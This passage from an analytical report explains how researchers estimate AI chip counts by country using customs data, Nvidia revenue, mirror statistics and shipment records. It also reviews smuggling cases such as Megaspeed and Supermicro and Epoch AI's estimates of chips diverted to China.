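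Analysts also use average prices to look for accelerators when they have no estimate of the share. They divide the value of a country's chip imports by the quantity to get a unit value, and a sudden rise may mean that more expensive chips are arriving. CEIC, a data company, reports in *China-US chip trade amid Nvidia's Trump deal* that the average price of a chip China imported from the United States rose from less than $1 in 2017 and 2018 to nearly $4 in early 2025. CEIC interprets this as a shift toward high-value products such as AI accelerators and advanced processors.

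A very small share of accelerators can produce such a rise. If ordinary chips cost $1, adding one $12,000 H20 to every 4,000 of them raises the average price to about $4. In a flow of one billion chips, that would be 250,000 H20s.

Other changes would have the same effect. If 3 percent of the chips were $100 processors, the average would also be about $4, without any accelerators. The average can also rise without any increase in imports of expensive chips. Suppose China imports 1,000 chips at 20 cents and 100 at $8, for an average of 91 cents. If Chinese factories start making most of the 20-cent chips and imports of them fall to 105, the average rises to $4. Prices can also go up for the same products. Tom's Hardware found that higher memory prices inflated the 96 percent increase in the value of China's chip exports in the first half of 2026.

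Another problem with reading the American series as evidence of Nvidia chips is that Chinese import statistics list goods by country of origin, and TSMC makes Nvidia's high-end chips in Taiwan. Most H20s should therefore appear as imports from Taiwan, even though an American company sold them. The rise in the price of American chips may have more to do with processors made in the United States, such as some of Intel's.

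Unit values are more informative for narrow categories and single shipments. If the average value of the computers that one country buys from another under 8471.50 rises from $800 to $200,000 within a few months, the most likely explanation is AI servers. A single unit declared at $280,000 could be an eight-GPU server, and one declared at $3 million could be a 72-GPU rack. But a large storage system can also cost $280,000, so the price narrows the possibilities without identifying the product. Identifying it requires a model name, or at least a supplier that sells little besides AI servers.

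### Counting from Nvidia's revenue

Epoch AI's main count of Nvidia chips starts from the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for "compute", which leaves out most networking equipment. That revenue was $38.9 billion in fiscal year 2024 (which ended in January 2024), $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025 and $111.0 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026. Epoch AI subtracts 1 to 5 percent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each model's revenue by a range of prices.

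For example, Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter ending in January 2025. At about $37,000 per GPU, that comes to roughly 300,000 Blackwells.

This is the same division as in the trade formula, but most of the inputs are much better. The revenue figure comes from a company's accounts, and the accelerator share of it is close to 100 percent. Nvidia also discloses a good deal about which models it sold. The price remains uncertain, partly because Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers.

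Epoch AI could also check its results against totals Nvidia has disclosed. Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 6 million Blackwells outside China through October 2025. The Blackwell figure counts dies, and each chip has two, so it equals 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

The combined total of 6.84 million is 2 percent below Nvidia's 7 million, but the model overcounts Hoppers by 7.5 percent and undercounts Blackwells by 15 percent. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned some revenue to the wrong generation or set its Blackwell prices too high. The Hopper comparison isn't fully independent, because Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's disclosure. So the Blackwell error is the better guide to how far off the method can be, and it is much smaller than the 44 percent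 spread in the Malaysian estimate.

The revenue method doesn't show where chips end up, because Nvidia reports sales by the customer's billing location rather than by where the hardware goes. Beven reports that Singapore accounted for nearly 18 percent of Nvidia's sales, but that fewer than 2 percent of the chips sold there were delivered locally. The method can therefore show that Nvidia sold about 7 million chips outside China, but not how many of them are in Malaysia.

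Customs data show the declared destination of goods each month. They also include imported and exported chips from AMD, Google and other designers, whereas a revenue count needs a separate model for each designer. But customs data can count a chip again each time it crosses a border, and they miss chips that aren't properly declared. Nvidia's revenue includes a chip when Nvidia sells it, regardless of how a later owner declares it.

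Comparing a trade figure with Nvidia's revenue can show whether the figure is plausible. According to the X post, Taiwan's GPU exports to Malaysia from February to April 2025 were worth $5.33 billion. That is about 12 percent of the $43 billion Nvidia expected in revenue that quarter, which is a large but possible share. The true share may have been lower, because the export value can include server parts from other companies.

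The two methods can also be combined. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched an explorer that uses customs records to estimate each country's share of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself.

Using a country's share of world purchases can remove the need for an exact price. If the world bought 2 million accelerators, according to revenue data, and one country received 5 percent of them by value, it received about 100,000, whether the average price was $25,000 or $45,000. This assumes every country buys a similar mix of chips. If the country were China, and it bought H20s at $12,000 while everyone else paid $30,000, the same 5 percent would be about 230,000 chips.

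## Following chips through third countries

Dividing a trade value by the price per chip gives a number of chips. An analyst has to know where those chips ended up before adding them to a country's total, but trade records can list several countries for the same shipment.

### Origin, dispatch, billing and destination

A product's country of origin is where its last major manufacturing step took place. The country of dispatch is where it was shipped from, the billing country is where the seller sends the invoice, and the final destination is where the product ends up.

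Suppose a factory in Taiwan builds an AI server for a buyer in Singapore, who wants it delivered to Malaysia. A few months later, a trader in Malaysia ships it to China. If everyone files honest paperwork, the records look like this:

| Record | Other country named | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's accounts | Singapore | The buyer's billing address |
| Taiwan's export statistics | Malaysia | The last destination the exporter knew of |
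| Malaysia's import statistics | Taiwan | Country of origin |
| Malaysia's export statistics | China | Destination of the re-export |
| China's import statistics | Taiwan | Country of origin |
| Singapore's trade statistics | None | The server never entered Singapore |

An analyst relying on the manufacturer's accounts would place the server in Singapore, and one relying on Taiwan's exports would place it in Malaysia. China's import statistics correctly place it in China but don't show that it came through Malaysia.

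Nvidia's sales to Singapore are the best-known real case of chips being billed in one country and shipped to another. Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2025 attributes 18 percent of its revenue, or roughly $23 billion of about $130 billion, to customers with a billing address in Singapore, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent of revenue. Nvidia says customers centralize their invoicing there, as many multinational companies do, so the difference isn't evidence of smuggling. But counting chips from Nvidia's sales by country would wrongly place several hundred thousand accelerators in Singapore.

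A chip's seller, origin and final buyer can all be in different countries. *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), by the open-source investigators All Eyes on Wagner, traces six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, to two Chinese companies. On the Vietnamese route, Nvidia's Singapore branch sold the chips, which came from Taiwan and were traced through Vietnam to a company in Suzhou.

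Even governments can lose track of where a shipment ends up. In March 2025 Singapore was investigating a possible fraud involving servers that had gone to Malaysia. According to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025), the minister K. Shanmugam said it was unclear whether the servers had stayed there, and Singapore had asked Malaysia and the United States for help. Singapore could read its own customs declarations in full, but they covered only the first leg of the journey.

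A chip may also be in a different country from the company using it. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, explains that Chinese companies can generally rent restricted chips abroad legally, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. A GPU in Malaysia used only by Alibaba still belongs in Malaysia's count.

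### Comparing the two countries' reports

Most shipments appear in both the exporting country's trade statistics and the importing country's. Economists call a comparison of the two records "mirror statistics". *Tackling Discrepancies in Trade Data* (Bustos, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Harvard's Growth Lab makes this comparison for countries around the world to build a better trade dataset. An analyst can use the same steps to look for chips that took an indirect route.

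The analyst first makes sure that the two reports cover the same goods, period and direction of trade, and that they use the same edition of the Harmonized System. Countries often switch editions late. In 2007, for example, they reported their trade under five different classifications. When the 2028 edition takes effect, two countries' figures for some electronics codes could therefore differ even if the goods are the same.

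The next adjustment is for freight. Exporters usually report the value of goods as they leave the country, while importers usually add the cost of transport and insurance. The Growth Lab estimates this added cost from countries that report their imports both with and without it. It assumes the cost depends mainly on distance and whether the countries share a border, and it caps the estimate at 20 percent.

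That estimate is the same for all products, so it is probably too high for AI servers. Flying a 130-kilogram, $280,000 server with eight GPUs would cost $1,300 at an assumed $10 per kilogram, or less than half a percent of the server's value. If the general formula gave 5 percent for Taiwan and Malaysia, applying it to the $6.45 billion of GPUs that Taiwan exported to Malaysia in early 2025 would create a false shortfall of more than 8,000 GPUs.

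Timing can also create a gap, because goods that leave in December may arrive in January. The effect is usually small over a full year but can be large in monthly data. Taiwan's GPU exports to Malaysia in April 2025 averaged about $91 million a day, so a five-day delay would have moved more than $450 million of Malaysia's imports into May.

Re-exports require the largest adjustment when counting chips from trade data. The United Nations advises countries to list imports by origin and exports by last known destination. If a Taiwanese server reaches China through Hong Kong, China may record an import from Taiwan while Taiwan records an export to Hong Kong, so their records don't match even though both are correct.

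Here is a made-up year in which China reports importing $1,200 million of Taiwanese servers and Taiwan reports exporting $700 million of them to China:

| Step | Change | Gap left |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the two reports | | $500 million |
| Take 1 percent off China's figure for freight and insurance | −$12 million | $488 million |
| Remove $40 million that left Taiwan the previous December, and add $60 million that left this December and hasn't arrived | +$20 million | $508 million |
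| Subtract Taiwanese servers that Hong Kong re-exported to China | −$450 million | $58 million |

The remaining $58 million is worth about 1,700 GPUs at $34,000 each, which may have come through Malaysia or Vietnam. The gap could also come from exchange rates, or from a few exporters and their customers using different tariff codes for the same goods.

When an importer and an exporter report different amounts for the same trade, which one reports more is a clue to the cause of the gap. If the importer reports more, the goods probably arrived by a route the exporter didn't know about. If the exporter reports more, the goods may have gone elsewhere, or the importer may have missed or hidden them. Smuggled chips can produce either kind of gap. American export controls are not Chinese law, so a trader who deceives an American supplier may still declare the chips properly to Chinese customs.

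### How large a gap is suspicious

Large gaps between two countries' reports of the same trade are common even without diversion. In 2010, which Bustos and colleagues treated as a representative year, both countries reported their trade in about 31 percent of all possible country pairs. In nearly two-thirds of those pairs, the reports differed by more than 25 percent, a margin the researchers considered wide enough to cover freight and ordinary statistical differences. They also found that such gaps have become more common over time and are worse for individual products than for total trade.

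Many of those pairs include small economies with weak statistics, so the figures for large electronics exporters should be more reliable. But an unexplained 10 percent gap in a country's server trade is poor evidence that chips went missing.

A fairer test compares the gap with what is normal for the two countries. The Growth Lab measures each disagreement like this:

discrepancy = difference between the two reports ÷ sum of the two reports

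The result is 0 when the reports agree and 1 when only one country reports any trade. In the made-up example, the raw reports give 500 ÷ 1,900, or 0.26. The adjustments reduce this to about 0.04.

The Growth Lab then estimates how much each country contributes to the mismatches between its trade figures and its partners'. If Malaysia's figures differed from those of nearly all its partners, the Growth Lab would attribute the mismatches to Malaysia. If they differed from only one partner's, and that partner's figures also differed from everyone else's, it would attribute the mismatch to the partner.

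The researchers use these scores to decide which country's report to trust more, but someone looking for diverted chips could use them as a benchmark. If two countries' scores add up to 0.15, a discrepancy of 0.15 in their server trade is ordinary, but one of 0.5 needs an explanation. The test is rough because the scores come from total trade, and a country may record palm oil well and servers badly.

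The Growth Lab's estimates are much less useful for this purpose, because they combine the two reports and so remove the gap an analyst is looking for. The dataset also includes the original reports, but its most detailed version uses product codes from 1992, which don't include 8542.31, the code for loose processors. The conversion assigns 68 percent of that code's trade to one older code and 23 percent to another. An analyst of AI chips is better off using the figures each country publishes under current codes.

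Mirror statistics also cannot show that chips stayed where they arrived. If Taiwan reports exporting $5 billion of GPUs to Malaysia and Malaysia reports importing the same amount from Taiwan, the match is good evidence that the GPUs reached Malaysia, but they could have left the next day.

### Hong Kong's re-exports and Taiwan's missing reports

Hong Kong has its own customs service and publishes trade figures separate from mainland China's. Nearly all its exports are re-exports, meaning goods imported and sent on without further manufacturing. Its statistics break re-exports down by origin and destination, which allows the $450 million adjustment in the example.

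The value to subtract is the one Hong Kong reports when the goods leave, because it includes the trader's markup, as China's import figure does. If Taiwan had valued the same servers at $430 million when it sent them to Hong Kong, subtracting that amount would leave a gap of $78 million instead of $58 million. The extra $20 million would be the trader's markup rather than chips.

Hong Kong's trade statistics leave out cargo that only changes planes or ships there on its way to the mainland, if a single transport contract covers the whole journey. This doesn't distort the comparison when the Taiwanese exporter names mainland China as the destination. But if the exporter names Hong Kong, the comparison will show a gap that Hong Kong's re-export figures don't account for.

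Analysts can avoid much of this trouble by treating Hong Kong and the mainland as one destination. They add up what both import from the rest of the world and subtract what Hong Kong exports to it. Chips that stay in Hong Kong then count as China's. That suits a study of American export controls, which cover both places, but it would overstate the number of chips on the mainland.

Taiwan does not report its trade to UN Comtrade, the United Nations' trade database, from which the Growth Lab takes its raw figures. Other countries' trade with Taiwan mostly appears there under "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified". A dataset built only from Comtrade therefore includes Malaysia's reported imports from Taiwan but not Taiwan's reported exports to Malaysia.

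When only one country reports a flow, the Growth Lab's method generally uses that report without adjustment. Taiwan's absence from the data is a minor problem for most products but a larger one for AI chips, because Taiwan is their most important exporter. Taiwan publishes its own detailed trade statistics, so an analyst can add the missing export figures by hand.

### Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs

Shipment records, unlike aggregate statistics, can show that a single company imported a large share of a country's chips. The most important case so far is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company.

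Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Megaspeed split off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, in 2023. That November, four days after a change of ownership, it became an official Nvidia cloud partner. It had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of that year. By late 2025 it was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia and rented GPUs to Alibaba and others.

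Bloomberg found Megaspeed's purchases in Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. The data firm Big Trade Data compiled the records, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republished an account of the findings. They show imports worth at least $4.6 billion from 2023 through November 2025, including about 136,000 GPUs. C4ADS gives the same total but starts the period in 2022. A 2023 start fits the company's history better.

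The average of about $34,000 per GPU is plausible. If a Blackwell costs $37,000 and a Hopper $26,000, about 70 percent of the GPUs must have been Blackwells, which is consistent with Bloomberg's report that more than half were.

Shipment records also identified the seller. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used data from ImportGenius, a trade data platform, to trace nearly $2 billion of purchases by Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Most of the chips came from the American branch of a Chinese company under US sanctions. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* identifies the company as Inspur and the branch as Aivres Systems, a server supplier in California. Nvidia's accounts would not have revealed this trade because, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, Nvidia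 sells most of its data center GPUs through other companies.

Grunewald reports that Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 GPUs. At the average import price, the roughly 50,000 it did not find were worth about $1.7 billion. They outnumber the roughly 40,000 H200s that Grunewald estimates had entered mainland China under the licenses available since December 2025.

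Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, describes the same number differently. She writes that Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and that this count was 50,000 too low. If Nvidia checked the data centers against an incomplete list of sales, it could have found every chip on the list and still missed 50,000. That would fit Nvidia's statement in mid-November 2025 that its checks had found everything where it should be.

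There are several possible explanations for the gap:

- The chips were in storage. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. It later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had "counted every one". Nvidia has not said how many were in the warehouses.
- The import total counts some chips twice. A server that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia would appear in both countries' import records. Bloomberg's total could be too high if its reporters didn't remove such cases, though double counting could not account for more GPUs than Indonesia imported.
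- Megaspeed or someone else shipped the chips to China. US officials suspect that some of them went there. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling, and Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that it had no clear evidence of illegal transfers.

The warehouse explanation would be easier to accept if Nvidia published a count by site. According to Grunewald, Nvidia gave US officials the names of eight data center operators whose sites it had checked, but two of them denied having any of Megaspeed's servers. But a company that buys GPUs faster than it can find room for them will have many in storage. Grunewald estimates that the $2.5 billion worth of servers a company in Thailand reportedly bought would need more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity. At that ratio, Megaspeed's imports would need more than 180 megawatts. Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed's disclosed data centers were too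 small for what it had bought, which is consistent with either storage or diversion.

Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, although the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacements. Stanciuc reports that Malaysian records show at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, arriving in November 2025, five months after the ban. They may have come from server makers that already had them in stock. Nvidia also told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no.

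These GB300s cost about $44,900 each, less than the $51,000 to $55,000 that Epoch AI gives for GB300s in complete racks. The 17,544 chips would fill a whole number of four-GPU compute trays but not a whole number of 72-GPU racks. Megaspeed may therefore have imported at least some of them as separate trays. The 136,000 may already include these chips, since both counts cover November 2025. If not, Megaspeed's total is about 153,500.

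### The state of the investigations

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. US agents inspected Megaspeed in Singapore the following month and interviewed one of its executives. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) adds that local law enforcement took part in the inspection. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

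The two departments made all this public in November 2026 and promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". Singapore has said it is examining whether Megaspeed broke local laws, and Malaysia has said it is monitoring the company's compliance.

A week after the joint statement, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which bars it from buying advanced AI chips without a US license. *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* (Pereira, 2026) reports that the department cited a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other organizations could divert advanced computing products to unauthorized users. The department was judging what might happen, so the listing doesn't show where the 50,000 GPUs went.

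If the warehouse explanation is right, all 136,000 GPUs belong in the totals for Malaysia and Indonesia. If the 50,000 went to China, an analyst should move them from Southeast Asia's total to China's, but the import records are the same in both cases.

### Shipments sent on to China

Finding chips that left a transit country requires its export records. C4ADS (2024) searched more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. It also used trade data, including export records, to find a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted chips. The company had sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing.

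The match between the two legs suggests that the servers from Taiwan went on to Beijing, but the records do not prove it. Without serial numbers, analysts have to rely on the company's name, the description of the goods and the dates.

The September 2026 study by C4ADS applied this approach more widely and found 50 shipments sent on through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It counted only chips named explicitly in the shipment description, such as "H100", so it would have missed the same chips described as "server" or "computer parts".

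The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough for roughly 400 GPUs at $34,000 each. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025. The C4ADS total is much smaller mainly because the analysts found shipments by looking for chip names on export forms, and smugglers have reason to leave those names off. The total also excludes routes through countries whose records C4ADS didn't have, and goods that crossed a border undeclared.

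The total is a true minimum only if every match is a real accelerator. A description might mention an H100 only because the shipment contains a cooling part made for one. The 50 shipments have an average value of $268,000, so most are unlikely to be such parts, but a few could be. Checking each shipment's value and weight would catch most of these errors.

Purchasing records provide a separate check from the buyer's side. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* covers contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and names some of the buyers. One was CAICT, a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which bought four A100s for a communications management platform from a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. Restricted GPUs were often one item in a large order from several vendors, which makes them hard to spot.

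These contracts are evidence that restricted chips were for sale in China, but not of when or how they got there. An A100 sold in 2025 could have entered the country lawfully before October 2022. Some documents show only what a buyer wants. Shanghai Maritime University, for example, had not yet awarded its tender for two A800s.

### What shipment records add, and where outsiders cannot buy them

The main advantage of shipment records over national totals is that they connect chips to companies. An analyst can then look up a company's owners, ask its landlord whether the servers arrived, and compare its purchases with its electricity supply.

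Aggregate data remain better for measuring the size of a flow. According to the X post discussed earlier, Taiwan exported $12.6 billion of GPUs to Malaysia from 2023 through April 2025. Even if all of Megaspeed's $4.6 billion had come directly from Taiwan and gone to Malaysia, it would be just over a third of that total, which excludes Taiwan's exports after April. Other buyers must have imported at least $8 billion of GPUs.

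Shipment data can also vary a good deal between vendors. In October 2025, the New York Times traced nearly $2 billion of Megaspeed's purchases, and two months later Bloomberg traced $4.6 billion. The totals differ partly because the Times counted only the Malaysian subsidiary and Bloomberg included later imports, but some of the difference may come from the vendors' coverage. Analysts with data from only one vendor should treat its total as a minimum.

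The most serious limitation is that vendors sell records from only some countries. They offer detailed records from India, Vietnam, Indonesia and Malaysia, and of American sea freight, but generally have no company-level records from Taiwan, Singapore, Hong Kong or mainland China. Japan, South Korea and the European Union also keep most such information confidential. Outsiders can therefore see shipments passing through several transit countries, but not leaving the factories in Taiwan or arriving in China.

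Investigators are more likely to discover routes through countries whose trade records they can search. C4ADS found shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, three countries whose records it could search. Those countries may be important transit points, but they would stand out even if larger flows went elsewhere. In Singapore, suspected diversion has become known through government investigations instead.

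Pereira reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department asked data center operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain licenses before exporting advanced chips. When operators apply, their applications would show US officials some of the onward shipments missing from American export declarations. People outside the government would still have to rely on commercial records, and chips that a trader sends from Taiwan through Singapore to Hong Kong may never cross a border where those records are for sale.

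## Allowing for mislabeled and smuggled chips

Trade totals and shipment records both depend on what a trader writes on a form, and sometimes there is no form. An analyst has to allow for four problems, which affect a chip count in different ways.

| Problem | What the records show | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Honest classification error | Right country and value, wrong code | A narrow basket of codes misses the chips, but a wide one may include them |
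| False description | Right country, other goods and perhaps a lower value | Even a wide basket may miss the chips |
| False destination | Right goods, wrong country | The chips count toward a transit country |
| Undeclared shipment | No record of that border crossing | The chips stay in the total of the last country that recorded them |

If a customs broker mistakenly files an AI server as a computer part, its code changes from 8471.50 to 8473.30, but an analyst who uses both codes still counts it. False descriptions can distort the count more. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) cite press reports of sellers relabeling shipments as tea or toys. An analyst counting imports under electronics codes would miss those chips. The declared value is probably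 false too, because $280,000 would be an implausible price for a box of tea.

Most smuggling causes chips to be counted in the wrong country without changing the world total. If a server is declared when it enters Malaysia but not when it leaves for China, Malaysia's imports minus its exports will still include that server.

A Taiwanese case shows how far the records can differ from the truth. According to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), prosecutors say that 74 servers with Nvidia B300 GPUs reached China by three routes and the other 56 never left Taiwan. 何 (2026), in *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人*, reports that the accused tried to make it appear that all 130 were installed in Taiwan, and that customs stopped the 56 after noticing irregularities. The table assumes that exporters honestly declared the goods and the first country on each route.

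| Servers | Alleged route | Destination in Taiwan's export figures | Actual location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Through Indonesia | Indonesia | China |
| 16 | Direct | China | China |
| 8 | Through Japan and Hong Kong | Japan | China |
| 56 | Stopped before export | None | Taiwan |

An analyst using Taiwan's export figures would place 16 of the servers in China, and one using the customer's paperwork would place none there.

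### What the American cases have established

The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Those pleas make the case the best-established American example. Over about seven months, the company and Hsu had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Their paperwork misstated both the goods and the recipients, so an analyst could not have relied on either the customs code or the destination.

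Most of those chips may never have reached China. According to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*, a local news report from Texas, prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth did. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips for this case, which comes to about $28,000 each. At that price, the full $160 million would be about 5,700 chips, more than three times as many.

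Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan in connection with the scheme, and The Wire China reports that both pleaded not guilty. Gong's associates allegedly described GPUs as generic computer parts on the export paperwork. GPU boards belong under the code for computer parts, 8473.30, so the code can be correct even when the description is false. If the code and declared value were both correct, published totals would include the chips, but a search of shipment records for "H100" would miss them.

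The largest case involves servers from Supermicro, an American manufacturer that is not a defendant. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their end user. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The servers often went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the buyer's country. Trade figures for those two legs would place the chips in Southeast Asia, even if everyone had declared the goods and values correctly.

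One of the three defendants, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The third defendant, Steven Chang, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

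Sun's plea is strong evidence of a scheme, but it doesn't show how many chips reached China. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 GPUs, at about $31,000 each. At that price, the $510 million would have bought only about 16,000. Prosecutors also say that most of the buyer's servers went to China, which would mean at least 40,000 GPUs if those servers made up most of the spending.

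Physical inspections could also have missed the smuggling. Prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors thousands of non-working replicas in place of servers that had already left for China.

### Epoch AI's estimate from known cases

Customs totals don't identify smuggled chips, so estimates of smuggling start from court cases and journalism. The most detailed estimate is in Epoch AI's April 2026 report, which covers chips that physically entered China through the end of 2025. The report combines two estimates, one based on chips leaving lawful supply chains and the other on chips on sale in China.

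The supply-side estimate starts with a dozen alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, which together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI leaves out attempts known to have failed but includes chips that are only known to be missing.

Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and the chips missing from Megaspeed's data centers for about 111,000. Together they make up 89 percent of the list's total. The smallest entry is six A100s carried by a college student.

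Epoch AI then discounts the allegations. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips, reached China. It also applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median accuracy of 80 percent.

The midpoints of these ranges give a rough idea of the effect. Three-quarters of the Supermicro total, half of the Megaspeed total and all 30,000 H100-equivalents from the other cases add up to about 191,000. Multiplying that by 80 percent gives about 153,000.

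The last step is to divide by the detection rate, meaning the share of smuggling that has come to light:

total smuggled = smuggling in known cases ÷ detection rate

Epoch AI's median rate is about 25 percent, and dividing the rough figure of 153,000 by that rate gives 612,000. The full model, which draws random values for every input thousands of times, has a median of about 530,000 and a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

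Epoch AI puts the detection rate at 10 to 80 percent in its main text but at 10 to 60 percent in a footnote. The table shows, in H100-equivalents, how much the choice of range matters.

| Detection rate | All 282,000 in known cases | 153,000 after discounts | 109,000 after discounts, without Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2.82 million | 1.53 million | 1.09 million |
| 25 percent | 1.13 million | 612,000 | 436,000 |
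| 60 percent | 470,000 | 255,000 | 182,000 |
| 80 percent | 353,000 | 191,000 | 136,000 |

Lowering the detection rate from 80 percent to 10 percent multiplies any estimate by eight. By Epoch AI's figures, China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents lawfully or from its own factories by the end of 2025. With the discounted cases, smuggled chips would make up about 14 percent of the computing power in China at the high detection rate and 56 percent at the low one. The disagreement between the text and the footnote matters less because it barely affects the median, though it changes the low estimate from 191,000 to 255,000.

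There is little direct evidence for any particular detection rate. Epoch AI bases its median partly on the detection rates for tax evasion, about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, 33 percent. It considers drug smuggling a poorer comparison because chip diversion involves some financial fraud. It also expects a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades, since catching a repeat offender can expose earlier sales. Investigators might find most of the volume by catching a few large operators.

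Grunewald and Fist give reasons to expect a lower rate. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, had just six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit its investigations inside China. Exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations, so they have little incentive to find out where their chips end up.

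New cases are hard to interpret for the same reason. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) reports an October 2026 arrest over $300 million of Nvidia servers that allegedly went to China through Malaysia and Singapore. At $34,000 per GPU, that is about 8,800 GPUs. If they arrived before 2026, adding them to the list while keeping the detection rate at 25 percent would raise the estimate by about 35,000. But they may be some of the hidden chips already included in the estimate, in which case the detection rate should go up and the total should stay the same.

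Epoch AI seems overconfident about the minimum. It considers a true total above 300,000 H100-equivalents almost certain, yet its estimate from known cases leaves a 5 percent chance that the total is below 180,000. Unproven allegations can't establish a firm minimum, no matter how many other cases remain hidden.

### Epoch AI's estimate from Chinese resellers

Epoch AI's other estimate uses a different formula:

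total smuggled = number of resellers × chips sold by each ÷ share of smuggled chips that pass through resellers

The 2024 figures for resellers and sales come from Grunewald and Fist. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips and spoken to 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist allowed for the true number of distributors to be about half or double the 70 found, and used a range of 38 to 150. For sales they used 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI also estimates the share of smuggled chips that resellers handle, with a median of 82 percent.

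Taking the geometric mean of each range's endpoints gives 75 resellers selling about 1,565 chips each, or about 117,000 chips in total. Dividing by 0.82 gives about 143,000 chips for 2024.

The sales figure is the weakest part of this calculation. The news reports Grunewald and Fist collected suggest an average of about 200 chips a year per reseller, the bottom of their range. At that average, 75 resellers would have sold only 15,000 chips. Their range extends much higher because reporters had found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and a few large sellers can account for most of a market. That is reasonable, but they acknowledge that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders.

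Online listings provide some support for the higher figure. Grunewald and Fist found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards on three Chinese platforms. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives 98,400 GPUs in December 2024. That total could be too high, because some listings may be fake and two sellers may advertise the same chips, or too low, because the largest deals probably never appear online.

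For 2025, Epoch AI widens its range for the number of resellers to 20–200 because journalists published less about it. It also allows for larger sellers between April and July, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips entered China in those months, with one reseller handling almost $400 million. Over both years, the reseller model has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and a 90 percent range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

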